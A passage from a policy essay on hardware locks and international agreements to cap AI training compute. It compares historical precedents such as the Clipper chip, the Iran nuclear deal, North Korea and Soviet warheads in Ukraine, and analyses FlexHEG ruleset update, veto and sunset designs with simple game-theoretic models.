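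In the other direction, every leak strengthens the sellers' argument that the controls cost them revenue without stopping anyone. Falling compute needs also widen opposition to a global cap. A limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP mainly affects AI companies with large budgets, but a limit of $10^{22}$ restricts anyone who can run 16 H100s for three weeks, including universities and small firms that had no reason to lobby before.

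A leak can also strengthen political will for a while, as reports of chip smuggling did in the Senate. According to Hendrix, Senator Scott said of the door through which chips reach China that "the key must be thrown away". Locking a compute cap permanently would be a mistake, because someone must be able to lower it.

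## What happened to earlier locks and inspection regimes when governments changed their minds

No government has yet required a lock on AI chips, so nobody knows what would happen to one if the government changed its mind. The closest evidence comes from encryption and nuclear weapons, where governments have tried both hardware locks and inspections.

### The Clipper chip

By the early 1990s, US police and intelligence agencies feared that strong encryption would soon stop them from listening to telephone calls. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced "a voluntary program" to equip telephones with a government-designed encryption chip called Clipper, which police could unlock with a court order.

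Each Clipper chip had its own secret key, which the government would split between two keyholders, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury. During a call, the chip also sent an encrypted copy of the key for that call. NIST knew of no way to recover the call's key without both parts of the chip's secret key. FlexHEG's designers propose similar shared control, but both of Clipper's keyholders were part of the same government.

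Nobody outside the government had to use Clipper. In February 1994, NIST confirmed that the standard was voluntary and that the administration would not seek a law limiting other encryption. The government instead used export controls to press firms to adopt Clipper. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* describes those controls as the stick and Clipper, which firms could export freely, as the carrot.

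Firms turned down the government's incentive to adopt the Clipper chip mainly because they expected foreign customers to refuse the chip, according to Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, which draws on interviews with 11 people involved in the dispute. A German bank had little reason to buy a telephone whose decryption keys were held by the US government if it could buy one whose keys were not. In June 1993 a software trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products on the world market, compared with 133 American ones.

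Stewart Baker, then the top lawyer at the National Security Agency (NSA), told Jarvis and Martin that nobody had looked closely at the firms' argument. Companies selling in Turkey, for example, might have left the keys in Turkey under the control of Turkish courts. But the agency was badly placed to make this case, since "nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies".

The government made concessions in 1996. In July it proposed letting private companies hold the keys. In October it offered to let firms export 56-bit encryption, which has 65,536 times as many possible keys as the 40-bit encryption they could already export. In return, the firms had to work on products that would let police recover the keys. The offer ran for two years, but each licence lasted only six months, so officials could cut off a firm that made no progress.

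More than 50 companies joined an alliance to develop such products, but Jarvis and Martin could not establish whether the companies intended to deliver them. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support the policy in May 1997, and the European Commission rejected it in October. The Clinton administration dropped it around then.

The interviewees were recalling events from more than 20 years earlier, and some had reputations to defend. One former NSA official gave more weight to court rulings and public anger about privacy. But the court cases were still unfinished when the policy ended, and most of the others, including the co-chair of the government's encryption committee, attributed its end to the threat to foreign sales.

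The administration supported Clipper for more than four years, far longer than most of the chip measures of 2025 and 2026 lasted. It never had enough political will to make the chip compulsory, and the lock failed because few people adopted it. The administration could drop Clipper easily because hardly anyone had a Clipper telephone to replace.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The nuclear deal that Iran and six world powers reached in 2015 came into force and limited Iran's uranium enrichment. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, from under 1% in natural uranium to a few per cent for most reactor fuel and about 90% for weapons. Under the deal, Iran could enrich to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. In return, it got relief from sanctions.

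The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began checking these limits in January 2016. The United States Institute of Peace's *Timeline* records a stockpile of 101.7 kg in February 2017. The figure was this low partly because a large amount of material stuck in pipes no longer counted towards the limit, which Iran had come close to reaching before that change. The IAEA (2018) put the cost of its monitoring under the deal and a related inspection agreement at €9.2 million a year, which would buy fewer than 300 AI chips at the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier.

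In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. The day after the announcement, the head of the IAEA said Iran was under "the world’s most robust nuclear verification regime". Inspectors could show that Iran was keeping to the terms, but this didn't keep the United States in the deal, because Trump objected to the terms themselves.

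Iran kept to the main limits for about another year, while European governments tried to make up for its lost trade. HuffPost reported that the IAEA still found Iran compliant in August 2018. In May 2019 Iran announced it would stop observing some limits, and it exceeded the stockpile cap within two months. By the end of August, according to USIP, inspectors had confirmed enrichment to 4.5%. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, Iran was producing uranium enriched to 20% in January 2021 and ended the extra monitoring that came with the deal the following month. By December 2024 it was rapidly enriching to 60%.

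Iran was closer to a weapon than these percentages make it look. If a plant leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste, reaching 3.67% takes about 60% of the work needed to reach 90%. Reaching 20% takes about 90% of that work, and reaching 60% takes more than 97%. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites, so the US president who had given up the limits on enrichment was now using force to restrict it.

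The Iran nuclear deal needed continuing support in both Tehran and Washington, but its inspectors could check only Iran's compliance. Inspectors under MIRI's draft treaty would monitor both the United States and China, but they could not stop a later president from withdrawing while both countries were complying.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in December 1985. Its agreement to accept full inspections took effect only in April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). The Konrad Adenauer Foundation recounts that inspectors then found discrepancies suggesting North Korea had undeclared plutonium.

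In March 1993 North Korea gave the three months' notice required to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. The following year it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactor and its plant for extracting plutonium, in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. Inspectors put seals on the equipment, which could reveal a break-in but not prevent one.

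The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment and the oil shipments stopped. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*, North Korea cut the seals and disrupted the surveillance equipment between 22 and 24 December, then ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. The head of the IAEA protested by letter, but the inspectors left on 31 December.

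On 6 January 2003, the IAEA's board demanded that the inspectors return and deplored their removal "in the strongest terms", according to PBS's *Demands North Korea Comply With Nuclear Safeguards* (2003). Four days later, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT and cited the board's resolution as one of its grievances (KCNA, *Text of North Korea’s Statement on NPT Withdrawal*, 2003).

North Korea claimed that its 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect almost at once, because it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. In the toy example of a lock that takes three hostile years to undo, a friendly year resets the count, whereas North Korea held that its count had only paused.

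The IAEA referred the matter to the UN Security Council in February 2003, but the council imposed no penalty. The United States was about to invade Iraq, China opposed sanctions, and an attack would have put Seoul at risk from North Korean artillery. Six countries, including North Korea, began talks that August, and in September 2005 North Korea promised to give up its nuclear weapons. It tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions five days later.

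Other governments knew about the broken seals within days and had almost four years before the test. They could not agree on a response that was both strong enough and safe enough, and better monitoring would not have solved that. Governments might have much less time to respond to a forbidden training run, which a large cluster could finish in about a month.

### Soviet warheads in Ukraine

The breakup of the Soviet Union in December 1991 left the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal in Ukraine, with about 1,900 strategic warheads for long-range missiles and bombers and nearly 2,900 tactical ones for use on or near a battlefield. Moscow held the codes for these weapons.

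A permissive action link, as American engineers call it, is a switch that prevents a weapon from arming until somebody enters the right code. According to SIPRI's *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy*, Soviet missile crews did not normally have the codes and had to receive them from higher commanders before a launch. A crew that entered the wrong code three times was locked out.

Ukraine had no means of ordering a launch of the nuclear missiles on its territory, but President Leonid Kravchuk wanted at least to be able to block one. *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) draws on a history by Mariana Budjeryn to describe how he tried. Ukrainian specialists could not build him a blocking button, so he settled for a spoken code shared with the general in charge of the missiles, who was not to carry out an order from Moscow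 without it. This veto depended on the general's loyalty. SIPRI mentions a cruder way to block a launch, parking a truck on top of the silo.

Nobody knows exactly how long Ukraine would have needed to gain full control. Time's *Arms Control* reported that Ukraine was 12 to 18 months from cracking the codes, and another Time report gave the Russian military's figure of six months to a year. Both were press reports from the period, and Russian officers had reason to alarm Washington. Building the missing parts of a nuclear programme would have been a much bigger job, although the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, judges that Ukraine had the expertise to do it "in a relatively short time".

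Cracking the codes would not have given Ukraine a lasting deterrent. According to SIPRI, Ukraine lacked the satellite data needed to aim the missiles at new targets. One of its two missile types could not hit anything closer than about 2,000 km, which ruled out Moscow. Budjeryn adds that Ukraine could neither enrich uranium nor extract plutonium, so it could not have replaced the warheads as they aged. Historians have not agreed on how much building such a deterrent would have required.

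As well as relying on the codes, Moscow had moved all the tactical weapons out of Ukraine by May 1992, despite Kravchuk's attempt to halt the transfers. Some of those weapons may have lacked the switches. A Russian general who had been in charge of the warheads later said that not all of Russia's nuclear forces had them until 1993.

The strategic warheads took longer. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia in exchange for reactor fuel and other compensation, which SIPRI values at about $1 billion. In March the United States doubled its aid, to $350 million each for economic reform and disarmament. Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Ukraine had also been under heavy pressure from Washington and Moscow, and would have lost Western help during an economic collapse if it had kept the weapons. The last warheads had left by June 1996.

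The lock helped give negotiators the roughly 25 months they needed to reach the January 1994 agreement. During that time, Ukraine had no usable arsenal that a frightened government could have threatened to fire. But if the press estimates were right, 25 months was also long enough to crack the codes, so the lock can't fully explain the agreement.

Many Ukrainian leaders also had little interest in nuclear deterrence, and *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) found that such thinking was "conspicuously lacking" in their debates. The lock may have discouraged them from keeping the weapons. The diplomat who wrote Ukraine's non-nuclear pledge said the weapons were tied to Russian control systems, so "by being a nuclear power we could not have full independence". The cost was discouraging too. A Ukrainian government document held by the National Security Archive cites estimates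 of about $1 billion for a storage site and $400–500 million a year for reprocessing material from warheads.

SIPRI, by contrast, reports that in 1992 and 1993 most Ukrainian politicians favoured keeping the weapons, at least for a time. If so, the delay mattered more, because it gave the other governments time to change their offer.

In 2014 and again in 2022, Russia broke its 1994 promise to respect Ukraine's borders. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* notes that the agreement specified no consequences for a breach beyond going to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Any state asked to give up its AI chips in return for assurances would have good reason to cite this precedent.

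### Who wanted the lock and who held the key

| Case | Who wanted the limit | Who held the key | How long reversal took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | US police and intelligence agencies | Two federal agencies, later private companies | No time, since few people used it |
| Iran | Six powers, and Iran in exchange for sanctions relief | Iran, at its own plants | One announcement in Washington; under two months from Iran's decision to its first breach |
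| North Korea | The United States and the IAEA, and North Korea in exchange for aid | North Korea, at its own plants | Nine days from the first cut seals to the inspectors' departure; almost four years to a test |
| Ukraine | Russia and the United States | Russia | Ukraine never gained control; press estimates for cracking the codes ran from six to 18 months |

These four cases can't give a failure rate, because they were chosen for being well known and instructive. Decades of uneventful inspections in countries such as Japan get far less attention than one expulsion of inspectors. Even if the four were a random sample, three failures would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

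The cases help show how a limit fails. Iran and North Korea had kept their equipment, so they could restart within weeks of deciding to. The lock on the warheads in Ukraine held while Russia had the codes and still wanted the lock to work, and it was needed for only four and a half years, until trains had taken the warheads away. A lock on AI chips would have no such end date unless governments used the delay to negotiate something more lasting.

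### Supply limits or motives

Political scientists disagree about whether states go without nuclear weapons because they can't get the technology or because they don't want the weapons. If lack of access to the technology holds them back, controlling the supply of chips looks like a more promising way to limit AGI.

In *Atomic Assistance* (2012), Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, partly because the help gave them relevant knowledge and materials. Miller (2022), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that a civilian programme makes a bomb easier to build, but argues that it also makes secret weapons work easier to detect and lets other countries threaten to cut off its supplies.

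Others start from motives. Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* challenges the view that states want the bomb mainly for security, and proposes that domestic politics and ideas about national status matter too. Jacques Hymans's *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) goes further, arguing that few leaders want the bomb and that those who do tend to combine fear of an enemy with great national pride. In later work, Hymans found that many programmes stalled because governments managed their scientists badly, a technical failure that suppliers did not cause.

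The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, a 2011 review by Sagan, concluded that researchers still lacked robust knowledge of how civilian nuclear power relates to acquiring nuclear weapons. Sagan (2010) had criticised the habit of separating supply from demand, because each affects the other.

Ukraine fits that criticism well, since the missing codes and fuel plants made the weapons less attractive. North Korea wanted nuclear weapons enough to accept isolation and sanctions. By analogy, a lock on chips would probably most restrain governments that are tempted by AGI but unsure about it. A government that believes its survival depends on AGI would try to engineer a way around the lock.

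### Where AI chips differ

Clipper is a closer precedent for AI chips than warheads are, because AI chips have a huge commercial market and warheads have none. Nvidia compared kill switches to Clipper in 2025 when it argued against them. But buyers who disliked Clipper could choose from 143 foreign products, and buyers of the best AI chips have far fewer alternatives while Huawei produces so few. Foreign customers might therefore accept a lock on an AI chip that they would have refused on a telephone, at least until Chinese chips improve.

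Nuclear limits are also a poor guide because AI improves so quickly. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, so Iran's 300 kg cap could stay the same for the life of the deal. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls sixfold each year. If the uranium needed for a bomb had fallen that fast, after three years a 300 kg cap would have been as loose as a 65-tonne cap at the start. Iran could then have built a bomb while inspectors confirmed full compliance.

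The Ukrainian settlement also depended on warheads being objects that people could count and carry away. Once a warhead was on a train to Russia, Ukraine no longer had it. Governments could make a similar bargain over AI chips, but not over the weights of a trained model, which are too easy to copy.

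## How hard should a limit be to undo?

Unlike the lock on the Soviet warheads in Ukraine, a lock on AI chips would need changes while it was in use. Somebody would have to lower the cap as algorithms improved, repair flaws in the firmware, and perhaps raise the cap if the danger turned out to be smaller than feared. Whoever can make those changes can also remove the limit. So the designers have to decide how many governments must agree to a change, and what happens to the chips while those governments disagree.

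### How a ruleset changes

The most detailed answer is in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Aarne and Petrie, who also wrote the technical report on flexHEG, the proposed tamper-resistant processor that sits beside an AI chip. In their basic design, the manufacturer loads the public keys of a few major states or blocs into each processor, which then accepts new rules only if every one of those states or blocs has signed them.

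Requiring every approver to sign off on a change gives each one a veto, which favours whoever wants the loosest limit. Suppose the cap is $10^{25}$ FLOP and three of four approvers want to lower it to $10^{24}$. If the fourth refuses, the cap stays where it is. If algorithms improve by a factor of 6 a year, which is Ho and colleagues' central estimate, two years of deadlock would make the cap 36 times looser in effect. Adding approvers makes such a deadlock more likely, because the larger group will probably include someone more tolerant of risk.

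Chip owners might also keep using old rules after the approvers have tightened them. To prevent this, each update would expire after a set time, such as three months, and a chip with expired rules would lock down until its owner installed current ones. But expiry makes the veto far more powerful, because an approver that refused to sign the next update could shut down every governed chip within three months, and could demand concessions for its signature. If it had secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips, those would be the only ones still running.

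Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers extend the current rules. If one signature is enough, no approver can make demands of the others by withholding its own. But an approver could then sign a strict update in public while secretly extending the old rules for use in some of its data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but any two of three approvers could then withhold an extension and make demands of the third. Chips could prove remotely which rules they are running, although a government might claim to have lost the chips that fail to report.

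An expired chip could fall back on a baseline ruleset, which is stricter and permanent, instead of locking down. The baseline might allow any computation on a small, isolated cluster, and large-scale use of models that the approvers had declared safe. A deadlock would then halt frontier development but not most ordinary use, so an approver would gain much less by withholding its signature.

A ratchet would let the rules be loosened but never tightened. The simplest way to build one is to make updates voluntary, since owners will install only those that let them do more. Approvers could still veto any loosening. Aarne and Petrie imagine governments using a ratchet after a frightening incident, when they might ban nearly all large computations at first and add exceptions later.

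The ratchet protects owners against abusive new rules, but it also prevents the regular reductions that a compute cap needs. It would make every concession permanent too, because officials who came to regret a concession could not remove it from chips that had already installed it.

| Arrangement | Who gains a veto | What happens in a deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| All approvers sign, rules expire | Each approver, over new rules and over all use of the chips | Chips lock down |
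| One approver can extend | Each approver, over new rules only | Old rules continue |
| A majority can extend | Each approver over new rules; any group that can deny a majority, over all use | Old rules continue if a majority signs; otherwise chips lock down |
| Baseline ruleset | Each approver, over frontier development but not small-scale use | Chips fall back on the baseline |
| Ratchet | Chip owners over tightening, approvers over loosening | Existing rules continue indefinitely |

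None of these arrangements can stop a state with its own chip industry from making ungoverned chips again. Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading out the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make advanced chips alone. No state had a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips when they wrote in April 2025, but keeping it that way would require China and the United States to give up on chipmaking independence, which both are spending heavily to gain.

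### When breaking the agreement pays

A government that can leave an agreement to limit AI may still prefer to stay in it. Aarne and Petrie model this choice with two rival blocs that have made such an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each bloc. If one bloc secretly breaks it, the other eventually finds out and abandons it too, and they race. With probability $d$, the race ends in a catastrophe that is worth 0 to both. Otherwise one bloc wins, which is worth $W$ to the winner and 0 to the loser. The bloc that defected first wins with probability $p$.

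The first defector gets $W$ only if there is no catastrophe and it also wins, so it can expect $W(1-d)p$. Neither bloc gains by defecting if this is below the 1 it gets from keeping the agreement:

$$W(1-d)p<1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<\frac{1}{W(1-d)}.$$

Suppose winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Then a government would gain by defecting only if $p$ were above $1/1.35$, or 0.74, which is odds of almost three to one. Fast detection makes such odds unlikely, because the rival joins the race before the defector has much of a lead. If detection were instant and the blocs equally strong, $p$ would be 0.5.

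When a race looks dangerous enough, the agreement is stable whatever $p$ is. Even a bloc that was certain to win the race if it avoided catastrophe would expect only $W(1-d)$, which is below 1 when

$$d>1-\frac{1}{W}.$$

The threshold is $1 - 1/W$, which is one third when $W=1.5$. The report prints it as $1/W$, apparently by mistake. The two expressions agree only at $W=2$. At $W=4$, an agreement would count as stable under the printed formula once the risk passed 25%, but the risk actually has to exceed 75%. The 0.74 figure does not depend on this error.

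Suppose the government changes. The government that signed the agreement believed $W$ was 1.5 and $d$ was 0.3. Its successor thinks winning would be worth more and the danger is mostly hype. The same inspectors and chips still hold the first defector's chance of winning at 0.6.

| | $W$ | $d$ | $p$ must stay below | Expected value of defecting at $p=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government that signed | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
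| Successor | 2 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 1.14 |

The first government keeps the agreement and the second breaks it. Political will enters the model through $W$ and $d$, which are beliefs about what winning is worth and how dangerous a race would be. Technology mainly affects $p$. Better detection could in principle keep the successor in the agreement too, but only by pushing $p$ below 0.53, and between equals it can't push $p$ lower than 0.5. If the successor thought winning was worth more than about 2.1, even instant detection would not be enough.

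Technology matters most for governments with intermediate beliefs. With $W=1.5$ and $d=0.1$, a government would defect at $p=0.8$ but not at $p=0.6$, so better monitoring could determine whether it defects.

The government that signed also has to consider whether its rival will defect first. If the rival does, the government can expect only $1.5\times0.7\times0.4$, or 0.42, compared with 0.63 from defecting first itself. On these numbers, it would keep the agreement only while it put the chance of the rival defecting first below about 64%. That threshold is high, but an election in the rival country could push the government's estimate above it.

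Aarne and Petrie's model values losing to a rival at 0, the same as a catastrophe, which they accept is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.3, the 0.74 bound would fall to about 0.68. They also assume equal blocs. A leader with an 80% chance of winning the race, who valued winning at 1.5, would join the agreement only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. If its rival offered concessions that raised the agreement's value to the leader from 1 to 1.2, joining would be worthwhile at any risk of catastrophe above zero.

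The outcome also depends on beliefs in a different model, from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). The paper assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and examines how bad governments think losing control would be. If both states think it bad enough, a moratorium serves each one's own interest. If only the leading state does, it may pause while the other races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues argue from expert statements and opinion polls that the perceived harm is rising, which makes a stable moratorium more plausible. But it can fall again, and political views can change quickly, since a president who calls the danger a hoax may accept guardrails two months later.

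### Why the same inspections stop working

Technology can also contribute less as an agreement goes on. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries, one six months behind the other, that pause frontier development for three years. A follower that began cheating on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen capability. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that waited two years before cheating would need only 5.7 months.

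In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, a race is worth 1.0, and cheating that the rival doesn't answer in time is worth 3.2. If inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability $q$, cheating does not pay when

$$3.2(1-q)+1.0q\le 2.5,$$

or when $q$ is at least 32%. Inspectors need not catch most cheats, but they need more intense monitoring to get even a 32% chance as the available time shrinks. The cost to each country rises from about 0.86 at the start to 1.80 after two years. By then it exceeds the 1.5 that each gains by cooperating instead of racing, so neither would pay it.

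On these numbers, cooperation is possible for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it means the agreement can never start. It also can't start if the follower has as much compute as the leader, unless monitoring becomes cheaper. Gan chose the values for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts. Still, a treaty that freezes capability while letting chips accumulate will probably need stricter monitoring every year, and somebody has to approve it. The result also supports limiting chip production, since cooperation is possible for only 10.9 months if compute doubles every three months instead of every six.

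Inspections might even encourage a late sprint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that verification can calm the early part of a race, but that a lagging state may deploy an unsafe AGI first if it learns its rival is close to a usable one. The paper recommends sharing the prize as well, which in Aarne and Petrie's terms lowers $W$. Technology could help lower $W$ too, because FlexHEG chips could let other states run the leader's model privately without being able to copy the weights or remove the safeguards. The leader would still have to want to share.

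### Checking compliance or enforcing it

Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification agreement, under which states can check on each other but the chips prevent nothing, may well be more stable than one that the chips enforce. Under verification, a state that catches its rival cheating can respond at once, because its own chips are unrestricted. This keeps $p$ close to 0.5.

Under a binding ruleset, a state that has secretly learned to disable the restrictions can race while its rival's chips still obey them. With $W=1.5$ and $d=0.1$, suppose the first defector's chance of winning is 0.55 under verification and 0.8 under a ruleset. Defecting is then worth 0.74 under verification and 1.08 under the ruleset, so only the ruleset gives a state reason to defect. The defector could also refuse to sign any update that fixed the flaw. Some states might refuse to join a ruleset agreement for fear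 of being stuck under the restrictions while a rival races.

They also give the case against relying on verification. Both sides would still have large stocks of unrestricted chips, which they could immediately use for whatever the agreement had banned if it collapsed. The resulting race could be much faster and more dangerous than one that began with chips still under restriction. In the model, this extra danger raises $d$, which makes the agreement look more stable. But an agreement that collapses less often can still be worse overall if its collapse is more dangerous. If a verification agreement had a 10% chance of collapsing into a race with a 50% risk of catastrophe, the overall risk would be 5%. If a ruleset were twice as likely to fail but led to a race with a 20% risk, the overall risk would be 4%.

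The case for verification also assumes that the rival will answer a breach by racing. A government that expects a race to be deadly may prefer to wait and hope. Gan reran the example with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, and found that the leader's threat to restart was not credible at first, so no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. The threat became credible after 6.1 months of safety research had made a race more survivable, but by month 10.4 monitoring had become too expensive. Fear of AI therefore helps an agreement up to a point, but too much of it weakens the threat that enforces the agreement.

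A new president who dislikes an agreement can also leave it openly, as the United States left the Iran nuclear deal. Under a verification agreement, the country's companies could then start a forbidden training run the next day. Under a ruleset, they would first need other governments' signatures, a way to break the lock, or a supply of ungoverned chips, which could take a year or more to get. A ruleset therefore copes better than verification with a government that changes its mind, although verification copes better with one that cheats in secret.

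*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a compromise in which two states each commit their own chips to agreed rules for a fixed period, on condition that the other does the same. No outsider sets the rules, but neither state can revoke its commitment early, and each can verify that the other can't. If the commitments lasted a year and both states renewed them every six months, a state that stopped renewing would give at least six months' warning. A hostile government could still easily wait for its commitment to expire, and supporters of the limit would have to win the argument for renewal twice a year.

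### Correcting a limit that is wrong

All these delays slow down good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose the approvers set a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP, and researchers later find a way to train much larger models safely. Chip sellers would ask for a higher cap in any case, but now their request will be justified. If the cap instead turns out to be too high, a lock built to resist lobbyists will also delay safety researchers who want to lower it.

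The effect of the number of signatures is easy to see in a toy example. Suppose there are four approvers. When lobbyists push for a harmful change, each approver has a 30% chance of agreeing to it. When the rules contain a real mistake, each has an 80% chance of agreeing to the repair. If they decide independently, the chances are these:

| Signatures needed | Harmful change passes | Needed repair passes |
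|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 76% | 99.8% |
| 2 of 4 | 35% | 97% |
| 3 of 4 | 8% | 82% |
| 4 of 4 | 0.8% | 41% |

Requiring all four signatures prevents almost all harmful changes, but it also blocks most repairs. Requiring three of four looks better here, though real governments do not decide independently. One chip seller can lobby all of them, and a powerful ally can pressure several.

Majority voting creates a different danger, because the winning coalition can use the rules against whoever is outside it. It might slow down a type of chip that mostly one country uses, or refuse to relax a rule until the leading country shares its technology. Petrie and Aarne's technical report adds that an update could change who is allowed to sign later updates, so a large enough coalition could remove a member's vote. Major states would probably insist on a veto for this reason, which would bring back the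 four-out-of-four rule.

FlexHEG's original designer, David Dalrymple, wanted to prevent such abuse by building limits on future rules into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* judges this infeasible, at least for early versions. Engineers would have to formally define something like "disadvantages a particular state", and the firmware would have to apply that definition without error, because nobody could ever correct it. The report also says there is little guarantee that those with the power to set the rules would limit their own power.

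A more practical option in Petrie and Aarne's report is to require different majorities for different changes. For example, three of the four approvers might be able to move the cap anywhere between $10^{23}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP, while abolishing it or changing the list of signers would take all four. The approvers could then correct a wrong number fairly quickly without making the whole limit easy to remove. The permitted range would also go out of date, but more slowly than a single number. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* aims for similar flexibility by letting a small number of parties make changes.

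Sunset clauses offer another way to correct mistakes, because a limit that expires needs no majority to end it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limit. If the members could not agree on those conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. Finke found no precedent for writing such conditions into the treaty itself. The nuclear, naval and environmental treaties in the survey mainly set out how a member may leave, and none gives specific criteria for ending the whole treaty.

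A sunset clause gives the advantage to the limit's opponents, who only have to prevent an extension. Every five-year period also includes at least one American presidential election. Finke notes that the deadline would give lobbyists a date to organise around, and that companies expecting the limit to lapse could spend its last years preparing to race. The precedents are mixed. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely after its initial 25-year term. The United States and Russia extended New START, which limited their nuclear weapons, by five years just days before it would have lapsed, and Russia suspended its participation before the extension ran out.

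Five years is also far too long to keep a numerical limit fixed. If a cap loosens in effect by a factor of 6 a year, it would be almost 7,800 times looser after five years. It would make more sense to have a long-term agreement with numerical limits that expire quickly, which is roughly how flexHEG's expiring updates work.

Withdrawal clauses raise the same conflict for a single member. Finke proposes four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider who was catching up. In Finke's scenario no hardware keeps members in the agreement, and a state with no acceptable way to leave might break the rules. MIRI's draft would require 12 months' notice and have the other members certify that the departing state could not build dangerous AI. That would make withdrawal much safer for everyone else,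 but a member would hardly be free to leave, and a great power that wanted to would probably refuse the certification.

Guaranteeing small-scale use limits the damage from both deadlock and abuse. If a university can always run a small cluster and a hospital can always run an approved model, a coalition that controls the rules has less power over them. Letting rules expire every three months is also easier when expiry doesn't stop the hospital's model. However, nobody can reliably repair the guarantee later. A loophole would last as long as the chips, and an approved model might turn out to be dangerous after its approval could no longer be revoked.

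The guaranteed amount of compute would also become more powerful over time. If efficiency improved sixfold each year for three years, a week on 16 H100s could match a run of about $2\times10^{24}$ FLOP today, which is above the cap in MIRI's draft. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* reasonably counters that determined people will always be able to find a few unrestricted chips, so a rule against small clusters would mostly restrict those who obey it.
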